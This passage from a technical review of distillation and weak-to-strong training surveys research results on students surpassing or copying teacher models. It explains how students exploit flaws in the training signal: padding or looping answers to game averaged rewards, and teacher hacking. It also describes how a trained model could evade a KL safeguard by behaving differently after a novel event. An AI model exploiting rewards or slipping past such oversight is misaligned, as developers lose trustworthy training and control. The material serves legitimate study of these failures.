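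The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose the teacher's error has two perpendicular components, one of size 3 that the student can represent and one of size 4 that it can't. The teacher's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student gets closest to the teacher by copying only the first component, so its misfit is 16 and its squared error is 9. A student that could represent both components would copy both, with a misfit of zero and a squared error of 25.

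In experiments on predicting molecular properties, the measured gain closely followed the misfit. The theorem doesn't cover classification or training a whole neural network.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student classifier corrects its teacher when wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student tends to treat neighbours alike. If the teacher labels seven of ten paraphrases of a review correctly, a student that has to give all ten the same label matches the teacher best by getting all ten right. But the student gets all ten wrong if the teacher labels seven of them wrongly.

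The outcome also depends on how the student represents text. Lang and colleagues consider a teacher that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student built on a pre-trained model of sentence meaning does better than the rule and can classify reviews that contain neither word. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends their theory and traces the improvement to "overlap" examples in the training data.

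*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what prevents the student from copying everything. It notes that earlier theories gave the student greater capacity, regularised it differently or stopped its training early. The paper considers a student with none of these advantages, which solves the same linear regression problem as its teacher by the same rule. This student still cannot reproduce the teacher exactly if the teacher labels only a limited number of examples.

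Early stopping can have a similar effect. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves, also for linear regression, that a student trained for fewer steps can filter out noise in the teacher's weaker components. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student copies the teacher's components up to the complexity of the true function and barely learns the rest. The teacher's errors in this case come entirely from its limited capacity, so a student can sometimes avoid errors that aren't random.

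*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) divides a teacher's error into variance, which comes from the particular sample it trained on, and bias, which would recur with any sample. If variance dominates, a student can always achieve an error that falls faster with scale than the teacher's. The student can also reduce bias, but under narrower conditions.

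### Errors that the student learns

Burns and colleagues tested whether the type of error matters. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could easily reproduce its errors and hardly improved on it. They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels.

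A third version randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student reached about the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, which suggests that it averaged out the added noise but kept the teacher's own errors. In a related test, the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, and students began to copy the errors much sooner.

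The type of error is therefore another reason a teacher's accuracy can be a poor guide to its student's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two sets of teachers that have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. The paper also drops the assumption that the student can represent the true answer. In the Pythagorean example, if the student's own limits add a squared error of 4, its total rises from 9 to 13. If they add more than 16, the student does worse than its teacher.

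Developers can't tell from disagreement alone whether a student has beaten its teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the correct answers differ but each teacher and student gives the same answers. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's, because the part it failed to copy was a mistake. In the other, its error is 1 higher, because that part was correct. Developers can't distinguish the two situations with any amount of unlabelled data, so they need some questions with known answers. The number they need depends mainly on how many teachers they are choosing between and how those teachers differ, and much less on the size of the student.

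## Beating the teacher by adding a second source of reward

Developers who can check some of a student's answers can use those checks for training as well as testing. They add a *task reward*, which scores how well an answer performs the task, to the reward for matching the teacher. The task reward may come from a verifier or from a judge model with a list of criteria. It lets the student correct even the teacher's systematic errors, if it penalises them.

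### Why a task reward removes the ceiling

The *gradient* of a reward is the direction and strength of the change that training on it makes to the student. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) prove in *SMOPD* that the imitation gradient is zero once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The task reward's gradient is generally not zero at that point, because the teacher is rarely the best possible model for the task. Training on both rewards therefore continues to improve the student after it matches the teacher.

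Suppose a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, and a student that starts out matching it improves to 61%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the student's average reward rises by 0.01, while its reverse KL to the teacher rises from zero to only about 0.0002. If the improvement over the teacher is small enough, the gain in reward always outweighs the KL penalty.

How far the student then goes depends on β, the weight on the teacher term. The earlier formula for the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, applies here with the teacher as the reference model. For a task reward r(y), the best student is

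$$S(y)\propto T(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The table shows how often this student solves three problems of different difficulty for the teacher.

| Teacher's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 69% |

With a permanent teacher term, the model can thus beat the teacher, but only up to a ceiling. On problems the teacher almost never solves, that ceiling stays close to the teacher's level unless β is small. The teacher stops limiting the model only when β falls to zero.

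The idea predates today's language models. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) describes an algorithm for tasks such as parsing sentences. It completes some partial answers with the teacher's choices and others with the student's, then measures the error of the finished answers. This lets the student improve on a poor teacher. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict strong human players' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and in 2017 it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

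Microsoft's phi-4 (2024) is a language model trained largely on synthetic text, with GPT-4o as a teacher. It outscored GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, though it remained far behind on recall of facts. Its developers also used sources other than the teacher, including selected human writing and tests that ran generated code.

### Ways to combine the two rewards

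A student that rarely succeeds learns little from a task reward alone, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. If the student succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 8% when p is 1%, and 94% when p is 30%. A teacher that grades every token provides a signal even when every answer fails, and can improve the student until it succeeds often enough for the task reward to help.

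Imitating a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose a problem has an elegant solution and a laborious one. The teacher chooses the elegant method 90% of the time and solves the problem 92% of the time overall. The student succeeds in 20% of its attempts at the elegant method and 50% of its attempts at the laborious one. It currently chooses the elegant method 30% of the time, so its overall success rate is 41%. If it copies the teacher's choice of method without getting better at either method, its success rate falls to 23%. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that imitating the teacher at a single token need not raise the expected reward, because the reward depends on how well the student can continue from there. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) argues that adding a task reward to the imitation loss does not resolve this conflict between imitation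 and reward.

One option is to use the two rewards one after the other, as AlphaGo's developers did. The student first imitates the teacher's answers and then trains on the task reward alone. The optimum of the second stage doesn't depend on the teacher, but the first stage can still affect how close training gets to it. If imitation has made the student's answers less varied, reinforcement learning has fewer alternatives to explore.

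Another option is to keep a weighted teacher term throughout training. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ramos, Alves and Martins, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student to work with very long documents. After supervised fine-tuning, it combined GRPO with a reverse KL penalty towards a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A teacher weight of zero gave the worst results, 0.5 gave the best, and 0.7 was about as good. The combination also did better on long documents than either GRPO or distillation alone. The whole recipe raised the average score on RULER, a test of long-context skills, from 64.5 to 74.8, and the score at the longest setting, 128,000 tokens, from 11.0 to 44.5. A student this much smaller than its teacher is probably still far below the ceiling, so these results mainly show that the teacher makes learning more efficient.

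The SMOPD experiments bear more directly on the ceiling. Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter teacher mainly for usefulness and another mainly for harmlessness, then distilled the average of their probabilities into one student. The teachers scored 5.50 and 5.52 on the average of the two qualities. Distillation alone brought the student to 5.54, and adding a task reward that weighted both qualities equally brought it to 5.64. The task reward without distillation gave 5.50. The order of these scores fits the theory, but the same reward models supplied the training reward and scored the final answers. In the main runs of a separate experiment on calling software tools, the students scored just below their best teachers.

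A third option is to fade the teacher out. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method that splits the teacher's gradient at each token into a part along the task reward's gradient and a part at right angles to it. The method compares the two parts to rank tokens, and the share of tokens that receive teacher guidance falls gradually from all to none. Early training benefits from the teacher, and the final objective is the task reward.

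### HuatuoGPT-3 and answers that retire

Developers can also use the student's progress to decide when to drop each teacher answer. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces OnePO, a method of this kind for training medical models. A stronger model writes one answer to each prompt in advance. The student writes eight, and the teacher's answer may replace one of them in the group that GRPO compares. OnePO scores all the answers with the same task reward.

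Simply adding teacher answers to the group works badly at first. In the usual formula, the update for a teacher token is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for that token. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The tokens the student most needs to learn therefore have almost no effect, a problem Chen and colleagues call gradient starvation. In supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding factor is 1 − p, which is largest when p is small. OnePO restores roughly this strength when p is below 0.1 and the teacher's answer is better than the group's average. Above 0.1, it uses the ordinary GRPO update.

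To isolate the problem, the team invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and asked models to name the most powerful medicine of 2026. The teacher's answers praised the drug without revealing that it was fictional. A student earned 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1.0 for recognising that the drug was invented. Reinforcement learning without a teacher failed because the student never came across the name. Adding teacher answers in the usual way left the reward near zero. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning plateaued at 0.5, while OnePO reached 1.0. This clearly tests whether a student can learn from a teacher and then correct it, but it covers only one invented fact.

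Later in training, the teacher's answers start to hold the student back. Suppose the student's best answer earns a reward of 0.8, its average is 0.5 and the teacher's answer earns 0.7. GRPO makes the teacher's answer more likely because its reward is above average, even though the student has already found a better answer. OnePO therefore keeps a teacher answer only if it earns a strictly higher reward than the student's best current answer.

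The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 20,000 examples, with two larger models for comparison. HealthBench uses a judge model to grade responses in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. MedXpertQA consists of difficult medical questions with known answers.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
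| Student before training | 22.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 Chat (teacher) | 51.9 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (teacher) | 55.1 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 44.3 |
| Task reward, no teacher | 59.8 | 25.2 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Imitate GPT-5 Chat, then task reward | 63.6 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 21.5 |
| OnePO with GPT-5 Chat | 65.4 | 39.1 | 35.3 | 24.9 |
| Imitate DeepSeek, then task reward | 64.5 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 22.5 |
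| OnePO with DeepSeek | 67.2 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 25.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 70.1 | 49.4 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8 | 32.1 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

With DeepSeek as the teacher, the OnePO student scored 12.1 points higher than its teacher on HealthBench. A student trained on the task reward alone beat the same teacher by 4.7 points, so OnePO added another 7.4. OnePO beat the older method of imitating the teacher first by 2.7 points. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-8B, the student still scored 66.0.

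The clearest evidence that old teacher answers hold a student back comes from a run that never dropped them. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, the HealthBench score fell from 65.4 to 52.7, which was below the 59.8 a student reached without a teacher and close to the teacher's own 51.9. Weaker rules for dropping answers, such as keeping a teacher answer while it beat the student's average, also made progress stop earlier.

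### A weak teacher as a direction

A teacher can help without ever being a target. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use a small model that has already had reinforcement learning to speed up the training of a larger one. Their method, OPRD, compares the small model with its own earlier version and finds the direction in which training changed its preferences at each token. Let d be this direction, scaled to length 1, and g the student's gradient from the task reward. OPRD trains with

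$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

where λ is normally 0.5. In two dimensions, if d is (1, 0) and g is (2, 3), the update becomes (3, 3). If g is (−2, 3), the task reward opposes the teacher's change, and the update becomes (−3, 3), which moves the student away from the teacher faster. (Training phases in this second case gradually, because a weak student's early answers are less reliable.) If g is zero, the update is zero. The teacher therefore changes how strongly the student moves along one line, but the points at which training would stop remain those of the task reward.

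In the team's main experiments, the teacher was about half the student's size. The students' scores are averages over five points during training, so they reflect how quickly the students learned as well as how well they performed at the end.

| | Mathematics | Logic and puzzles | Code | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
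| Task reward only | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| Distillation only | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Both, with the teacher faded out | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Gradually removing the teacher helped in mathematics, but in code it did worse than distillation alone. OPRD was the best training method in all four fields. Because OPRD has the same objective as the task reward alone, its lead over that method must come from faster learning or a better optimization path, and a longer run might narrow the gap. One teacher solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles, but its student solved about 88%.

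Yang and colleagues' reward extrapolation also uses the difference between a teacher and a reference model, but makes that difference part of the target. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar method that builds an imaginary teacher from the difference between two small models. In Park and colleagues' comparison on three tasks, that method averaged 49.2 and OPRD averaged 60.8. They took that method's settings from its original paper, and better tuning might have raised its score.

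OPRD can't help when the task reward gives no signal, because it only rescales the student's existing gradient. A 1.7-billion-parameter student that mostly gave invalid answers to the logic puzzles stayed below 20% with OPRD, while ordinary distillation brought it to 40.5%. The direction of the teacher's change can also include irrelevant habits. On one puzzle, reinforcement learning had made the teacher's answers much shorter, and the OPRD student shortened its own answers and stalled at 52.5%. When the team measured the change from a later version of the teacher, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%.

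### Weaker teachers in pre-training

In pre-training, the second source of information is the text itself. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. They weighted the forward KL from the teacher by α and the loss for predicting the actual next token by 1 − α.

Most of the teachers helped, including some weaker than the student. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens predicted text slightly worse than a student trained without distillation. With this teacher, the student's prediction error, measured as perplexity, fell by 0.9% on familiar kinds of text and by 4.4% on other kinds. Its accuracy on 15 benchmarks rose by 1.5% in relative terms. When the same teacher had been trained on only 30 billion tokens, the student's accuracy rose by 1.3%, but its predictions got slightly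 worse on both kinds of text. Lu and Liu chose the best of six values of α separately for each measure, which somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation.

These gains are in what training achieves in practice, not in its theoretical optimum. If P is the true distribution of the text, a fully optimised student would match (1 − α)P + αT, so a teacher that differs from P moves this optimum away from P. But when data is limited, the text shows only one continuation at each position, while even a weak teacher gives probabilities for every possible continuation. The best α for the weakest teachers was usually 0.2, which leaves 80% of the weight on the real text.

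### The new ceiling

Once the teacher's influence is gone, the quality of the task reward sets the ceiling. The student can reach a perfect score if the verifier is complete and accurate, but with a judge model it can get no further than the best answer the judge can recognise, just as VCap's ceiling depended on the model that checked its captions.

In HuatuoGPT-3, the student's training resembled the test on which it beat its teacher. Half of the 20,000 training examples used criteria modelled on HealthBench, and the model that graded the answers had learned from GPT-4.1's gradings. GPT-4.1 also grades the main HealthBench test. On MedXpertQA, which compares answers with a key, the best 8-billion-parameter student scored 25.9, far below its teacher's 44.3. The student had surpassed its teacher at writing answers that meet HealthBench-style criteria, but not in medical knowledge. It also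 led on HealthBench Professional, which uses a different judge and adjusts for length, and this suggests that the improvement wasn't specific to one grader. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grading by a model can't fully prevent reward hacking.

### What is lost when the teacher is let go

Keeping a student close to a trusted teacher can also be a safeguard, because it gives the student less freedom to exploit flaws in the task reward. Chen and colleagues used no KL penalty, so once the teacher's answers are no longer used, nothing in the objective keeps their student near a trusted model.

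Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit is a weak safeguard when its reference model only imitates a trustworthy person. Suppose that person would never take some harmful action. A reverse KL penalty measured from the person's true behaviour would be infinite if the student ever took it. An imitator that has only seen examples can't be certain that the person would never take the action, and might give it a probability of 0.001 in an unfamiliar situation. If the student always takes the action in that situation, the penalty is ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, per decision, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

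Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of past behaviour and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation is that the person behaves normally until some new event occurs and then does whatever maximises the reward. Past data can't count against this explanation if the event has never happened. If describing the switch adds 20 bits to the explanation, a student can follow the reward-maximising behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and they prove that this happens extremely slowly.

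The argument applies most directly to agents capable enough to find such strategies, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. But they did fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral, an openly available model. Mixtral did not assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

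They show that another common measure of distance would work even worse than KL, so they don't conclude that developers should drop the KL limit. Instead, they propose measuring closeness to an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. In theory, this prevents the student from exploiting the imitator's uncertainty, but the exact method requires too much computation to run, and they had no practical version to test.

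## How the teacher's mistakes pass to the student

A student rewarded for matching its teacher can copy errors that appear in the teacher's own answers. It can also exploit the teacher by learning to write text that earns a high reward even though the teacher would rarely write it. This can happen even when the teacher's own answers are fine, so testing the teacher alone won't predict it.

### A planted error

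To measure copying, researchers need a teacher error that has a known rate and that the student doesn't already make. *ErrOPD* created one in a task where a model reads eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and returns a list with a score for each. It fine-tuned teachers on examples in which about one list in five stopped after the seventh item, and the teachers ended the list early in 19% to 22% of their sampled answers. Before learning from these teachers, the students had trained on complete lists and made this error in at most one of about 800 samples.

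Each student then trained for 42 steps of on-policy distillation, with either reverse or forward KL. With forward KL, the student still writes the text, but at every position the software draws a token from the teacher's probabilities and trains the student to predict it. The table shows how much the student's error rate rose, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's error rate | Rise with reverse KL | Rise with forward KL |
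|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

The team found the same difference between forward and reverse KL with a repeated item number and with two errors in database queries. Even when the teacher ended the list early 78% of the time, a student trained with reverse KL picked up none of this habit in 42 steps, while one trained with forward KL ended the list early 63% of the time. Piskorz and colleagues found a similar difference with a teacher told to reason in Spanish, whose students adopted the language with forward KL but not with reverse KL.

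Students trained with forward KL more readily learned to make the teacher's kind of error than to reproduce it exactly. One teacher added the same sentence after 14% of its database queries. Its forward-KL students learned to add text after 25% of theirs, but they never wrote the teacher's sentence.

### Why reverse KL copies rare errors slowly

Both objectives have their optimum at the teacher, errors included, so the difference is in how fast training approaches it. Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error at the decisive token, and p the student's. A simplified calculation gives the speed at which each objective changes the logarithm of the student's odds:

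$$\text{reverse KL: }\;2p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]\qquad\text{forward KL: }\;2(q-p)$$

Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it, so training barely changes the probability of a token the student almost never writes. The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in HuatuoGPT-3, where it kept the student from learning unfamiliar words from its teacher. The table shows both speeds for a teacher that makes the error 20% of the time.

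| Student's probability of the error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

For the rarest error, forward KL pushes about 49 times as hard. At 10%, the two are nearly equal.

The team ruled out several other explanations. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the student's parameters more than forward KL did, yet in the first five runs it raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. Computing reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, so that every token counted whether or not it was sampled, also passed on almost none of the teacher's mistakes in 42 steps. That was enough training to pass them on, because plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers for the same number of steps raised the error rate by 10.1 points.

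The most direct test changed only the strength of the update at the token where the list could end early. It kept the direction of the reverse-KL update but scaled it up to the size that forward KL would have given it. Students then made the error in 20% of samples with Qwen3 and 24% with Llama. Just tripling the reverse-KL update at that token raised Qwen3's error rate to 7%. The opposite experiment used forward KL but reduced its update at that token to reverse KL's size. Students then picked up the error about half as often with Qwen3 and not at all with Llama.

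These results strongly support the explanation, but the formula doesn't predict timing well. It predicted that no run would acquire the error even in five times as many steps, but some runs did.

### When reverse KL does pass errors on

Over 210 steps, the student came to make the error about as often as the teacher in three of eight Qwen3 runs with reverse KL. In the other five, it never made the error in more than one of 800 samples. On the same task, the student's error rate also rose to about the teacher's in two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs. The absence of the error after a short run is therefore weak evidence that it won't appear in a longer one.

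The delay also disappears if the student already makes the error occasionally. A Qwen3 student's error rate rose 11.7 points in 42 steps when it started at 0.11%, but 1.0 point when it started at 0.05%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. As the error becomes more common, the next reverse-KL update gets stronger, which fits the sharp threshold.

A teacher can also pass on an error that the student rarely makes while correcting one that it makes often. One experiment used a student built to often continue past the end of the list but never stop early. Feedback from a teacher with a planted early-stopping error corrected the overrun but also taught the student to stop early in 9% of samples. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well, and its student almost never stopped early.

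Reward extrapolation, which pushes a student past its teacher, amplified errors that had started to spread. In a student that initially made an error 1.3% of the time, standard reverse KL raised the rate by 19.8 points. With extrapolation at λ = 1.4, the rate rose by 48.1 points, and the student made the error more than twice as often as its teacher. In the experiment with overruns, extrapolation increased the rise from 9 points to 95. When the student had almost never made the error, it usually remained rare under extrapolation, even though a student that fully optimized the objective would make it often.

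The delay may not apply to ordinary habits. In a mathematics run with about 57 times as much training (learning rate × prompts × steps), the team looked for phrases that were common in the teacher's answers but absent from 1,024 student answers. After reverse-KL distillation, the student had closed a median of 97% of the gap between how often it and the teacher used these phrases. Most of the phrases were made up of words already in the student's vocabulary, so they were probably easier to learn than the planted errors.

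### Unfinished solutions

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, studied a flaw that nobody had planted. Their teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images, did not finish 22% of its solutions to geometry problems within a limit of 1,536 tokens. The 2-billion-parameter student finished 65% of its solutions before training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions to a set of 900 problems raised this to 76%, but on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same problems lowered it to 63%.

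The distilled student's accuracy was 7.9 points lower than the fine-tuned student's, and 6.6 of those points came from problems that only one of the two finished. Distilling the fine-tuned student also lowered its completion rate from 76% to 62%, undoing some of what fine-tuning had taught. On questions about charts, where the same teacher finished 99% of its solutions, the two methods performed about equally well.

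The student already left many solutions unfinished, so reverse KL could amplify a common error. But a perfect copy of the teacher would have finished 78% of solutions, so copying can't explain why the student finished only 62%. When the researchers gave the teacher the student's unfinished solutions to continue, it rarely reached a conclusion, even with the answer in its prompt. They note that this doesn't prove the teacher's feedback caused the failure. Testing that would require a teacher trained to finish such solutions.

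*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a related weakness. When a teacher continued a student's flawed solution, it often reached the student's wrong answer, which it rarely gave when it started from scratch. When asked to list the errors in the same text, however, it was fairly accurate, and 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, whether its chance of recovering from the text was 7% or 93%. The test didn't measure how many errors the teacher missed, but it shows that a teacher can recognise mistakes that its token probabilities barely penalise.

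### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) defines *teacher hacking* as a student getting closer to its teacher while getting further from the true goal. For example, a student might start at −6 on a line, with the true goal at 0 and the teacher at 2. As the student moves to the teacher, its distance from the teacher falls steadily from 8 to 0, but its distance from the goal falls from 6 to 0 and then rises to 2.

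Researchers usually can't measure how far a model is from the truth, so the team let a third model, the *oracle*, define the truth. The oracle was a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first learned from 25,000 of the oracle's summaries of news articles. The student then learned from the teacher's token probabilities on 200,000 articles. Throughout training, the researchers measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle on articles the student hadn't trained on.

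When the student made 50 training passes over one fixed set of teacher summaries, its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new articles. The distance from the oracle didn't rise during the first one to three passes over fixed data, or when the teacher or student wrote new summaries for every pass.

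The variety of articles also mattered. When the researchers kept the total number of summaries the same but used only half or a fifth of the articles, with several summaries of each, the student's distance from the teacher hardly changed, but its distance from the oracle grew. Keeping all the articles and adding more summaries of each reduced both distances.

The team also found a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the distance from the teacher followed a straight line when plotted against training time on logarithmic scales. With fixed data, it deviated from that line around the time hacking began. A developer would need a comparable run with fresh data to interpret the deviation confidently.

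Fresh data doesn't stop a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. The *ErrOPD* students wrote new answers at every step and still learned the planted error. Fresh data also hasn't prevented exploitation in later experiments with longer answers.

### Repetition that makes the teacher agree

In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three pairs of mathematics models with on-policy distillation. Each student improved at first, but then, within about 30 steps, nearly all its answers reached the length limit, 30% to 60% ended in repetitive text, and accuracy collapsed.

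*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the teacher doesn't correct a student that repeats itself. Once a phrase has appeared many times, both teacher and student are most likely to repeat it again. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After 16 repetitions of a phrase, the KL divergence between student and teacher was 63 times lower. When the researchers gave the teacher a student's loop to continue, the teacher kept repeating it in 93% of cases. During training, the share of answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

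Careful reasoning loses some reward wherever the two models differ about the next token, but a repetitive loop loses almost none. Luo and colleagues also found that repeated tokens had an average advantage four to nine times that of other tokens. This did little harm while repetition was rare. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text, so they would have supplied roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the total advantage.

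The teacher's own answers give no warning of the problem. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* compares a Qwen3-4B teacher with its Qwen3-1.7B-Base student on competition mathematics:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

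A benchmark score alone would show this run as an improvement. The collapse was predictable before training began, because the teacher gave the highest rewards to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. A perfect copy of the teacher would almost never loop, so the optimum was much better than the result training reached.

Some of these failures occur because the student and teacher use different stop tokens, the special tokens that models write to end an answer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this mismatch occurs often. Whenever the student correctly stopped, the teacher gave the student's stop token a low probability, so training discouraged stopping. In a Qwen3 run, the student's probability of writing its usual stop token at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to near zero. The student gave the teacher's stop token a probability of about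 0.00000000001, so it almost never wrote that token and couldn't learn to use it. Treating the different stop tokens as the same action greatly reduced the excess length in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models.

That Qwen3 experiment used the same student and teacher models as the run in the table, so mismatched stop tokens may account for much of the 99.4%. They can't explain every case, because in another run answers became longer again late in training, after the student had learned the teacher's stop token. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports similar growth in length, repetition and cut-off answers with larger students, including one with 35 billion parameters.

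Several remedies reduce the influence of bad text on training. In the collapsed Qwen3 run, excluding answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes cutting an answer short once the two models have agreed too closely for too long, and reports better performance with much shorter answers.

Yu and colleagues instead focus training on the positions where the teacher and student disagree most. In their setting, standard distillation scored 6.9%. Training only on the 60% of positions where the models agreed most gave 7.2%, and training only on the 20% where they disagreed most gave 14.6%. Their full method reached about 20%, partly by raising the probability of tokens that the teacher favours and the student rarely writes. Those tokens may include the teacher's mistakes, so this could lead the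 student to copy more of them. In the *ErrOPD* experiments, mixing 5% forward KL into reverse KL raised the planted error rate by 9.6 points.

### Padding and stopping early

Some training recipes average the teacher's rewards over the length of each answer, which creates further ways to exploit them. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* describes two. Suppose the first T₀ tokens of an answer have a total advantage of A, and the student then adds filler until the answer is T tokens long. The average becomes

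$$\bar a=\frac{A}{T}+\frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar a_{\text{filler}}$$

If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have a total advantage of −50, their average is −0.5. Adding 900 filler tokens with an advantage of zero raises the average to −0.05, although the reasoning is just as bad. A student can also raise its average by stopping early. If an answer opens with 20 harmless tokens that have an advantage of 0.1 each, stopping there keeps the average positive and avoids the risk that reasoning would lower it. In the paper's experiments, one student's answers grew until they reached the length limit, and another's shrank to short, safe openings. In both cases the average advantage rose while accuracy fell.

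Averaging the reward over the tokens in each answer can give a student a higher score for departing from the teacher than for copying it. Suppose a teacher gives a one-token answer half the time and a 100-token answer the other half. A student that copies it has an average reward of zero. A student that gives the short answer only 20% of the time earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, on each short answer and ln(0.5/0.8) divided by 100, or about −0.005, on each long one. Its average reward is +0.18, higher than the perfect copy's. If the reward were summed over all tokens, the same student would average −0.19, and copying would be best.

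To fix this, the paper limits how large any single token's advantage can be, either by capping it or by compressing large values with a logarithm. Both methods stopped the runaway lengths in its experiments.

### Teachers that favour wrong answers

Even when an answer has a normal length and no loops, the teacher may give a higher reward to a wrong solution than to a right one. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by sampling 16 answers per prompt from a student and comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The table shows how often the wrong answer had the lower reverse KL loss, and so the higher distillation reward. The Gemma teachers graded a 4-billion-parameter student and the Qwen3 teachers a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

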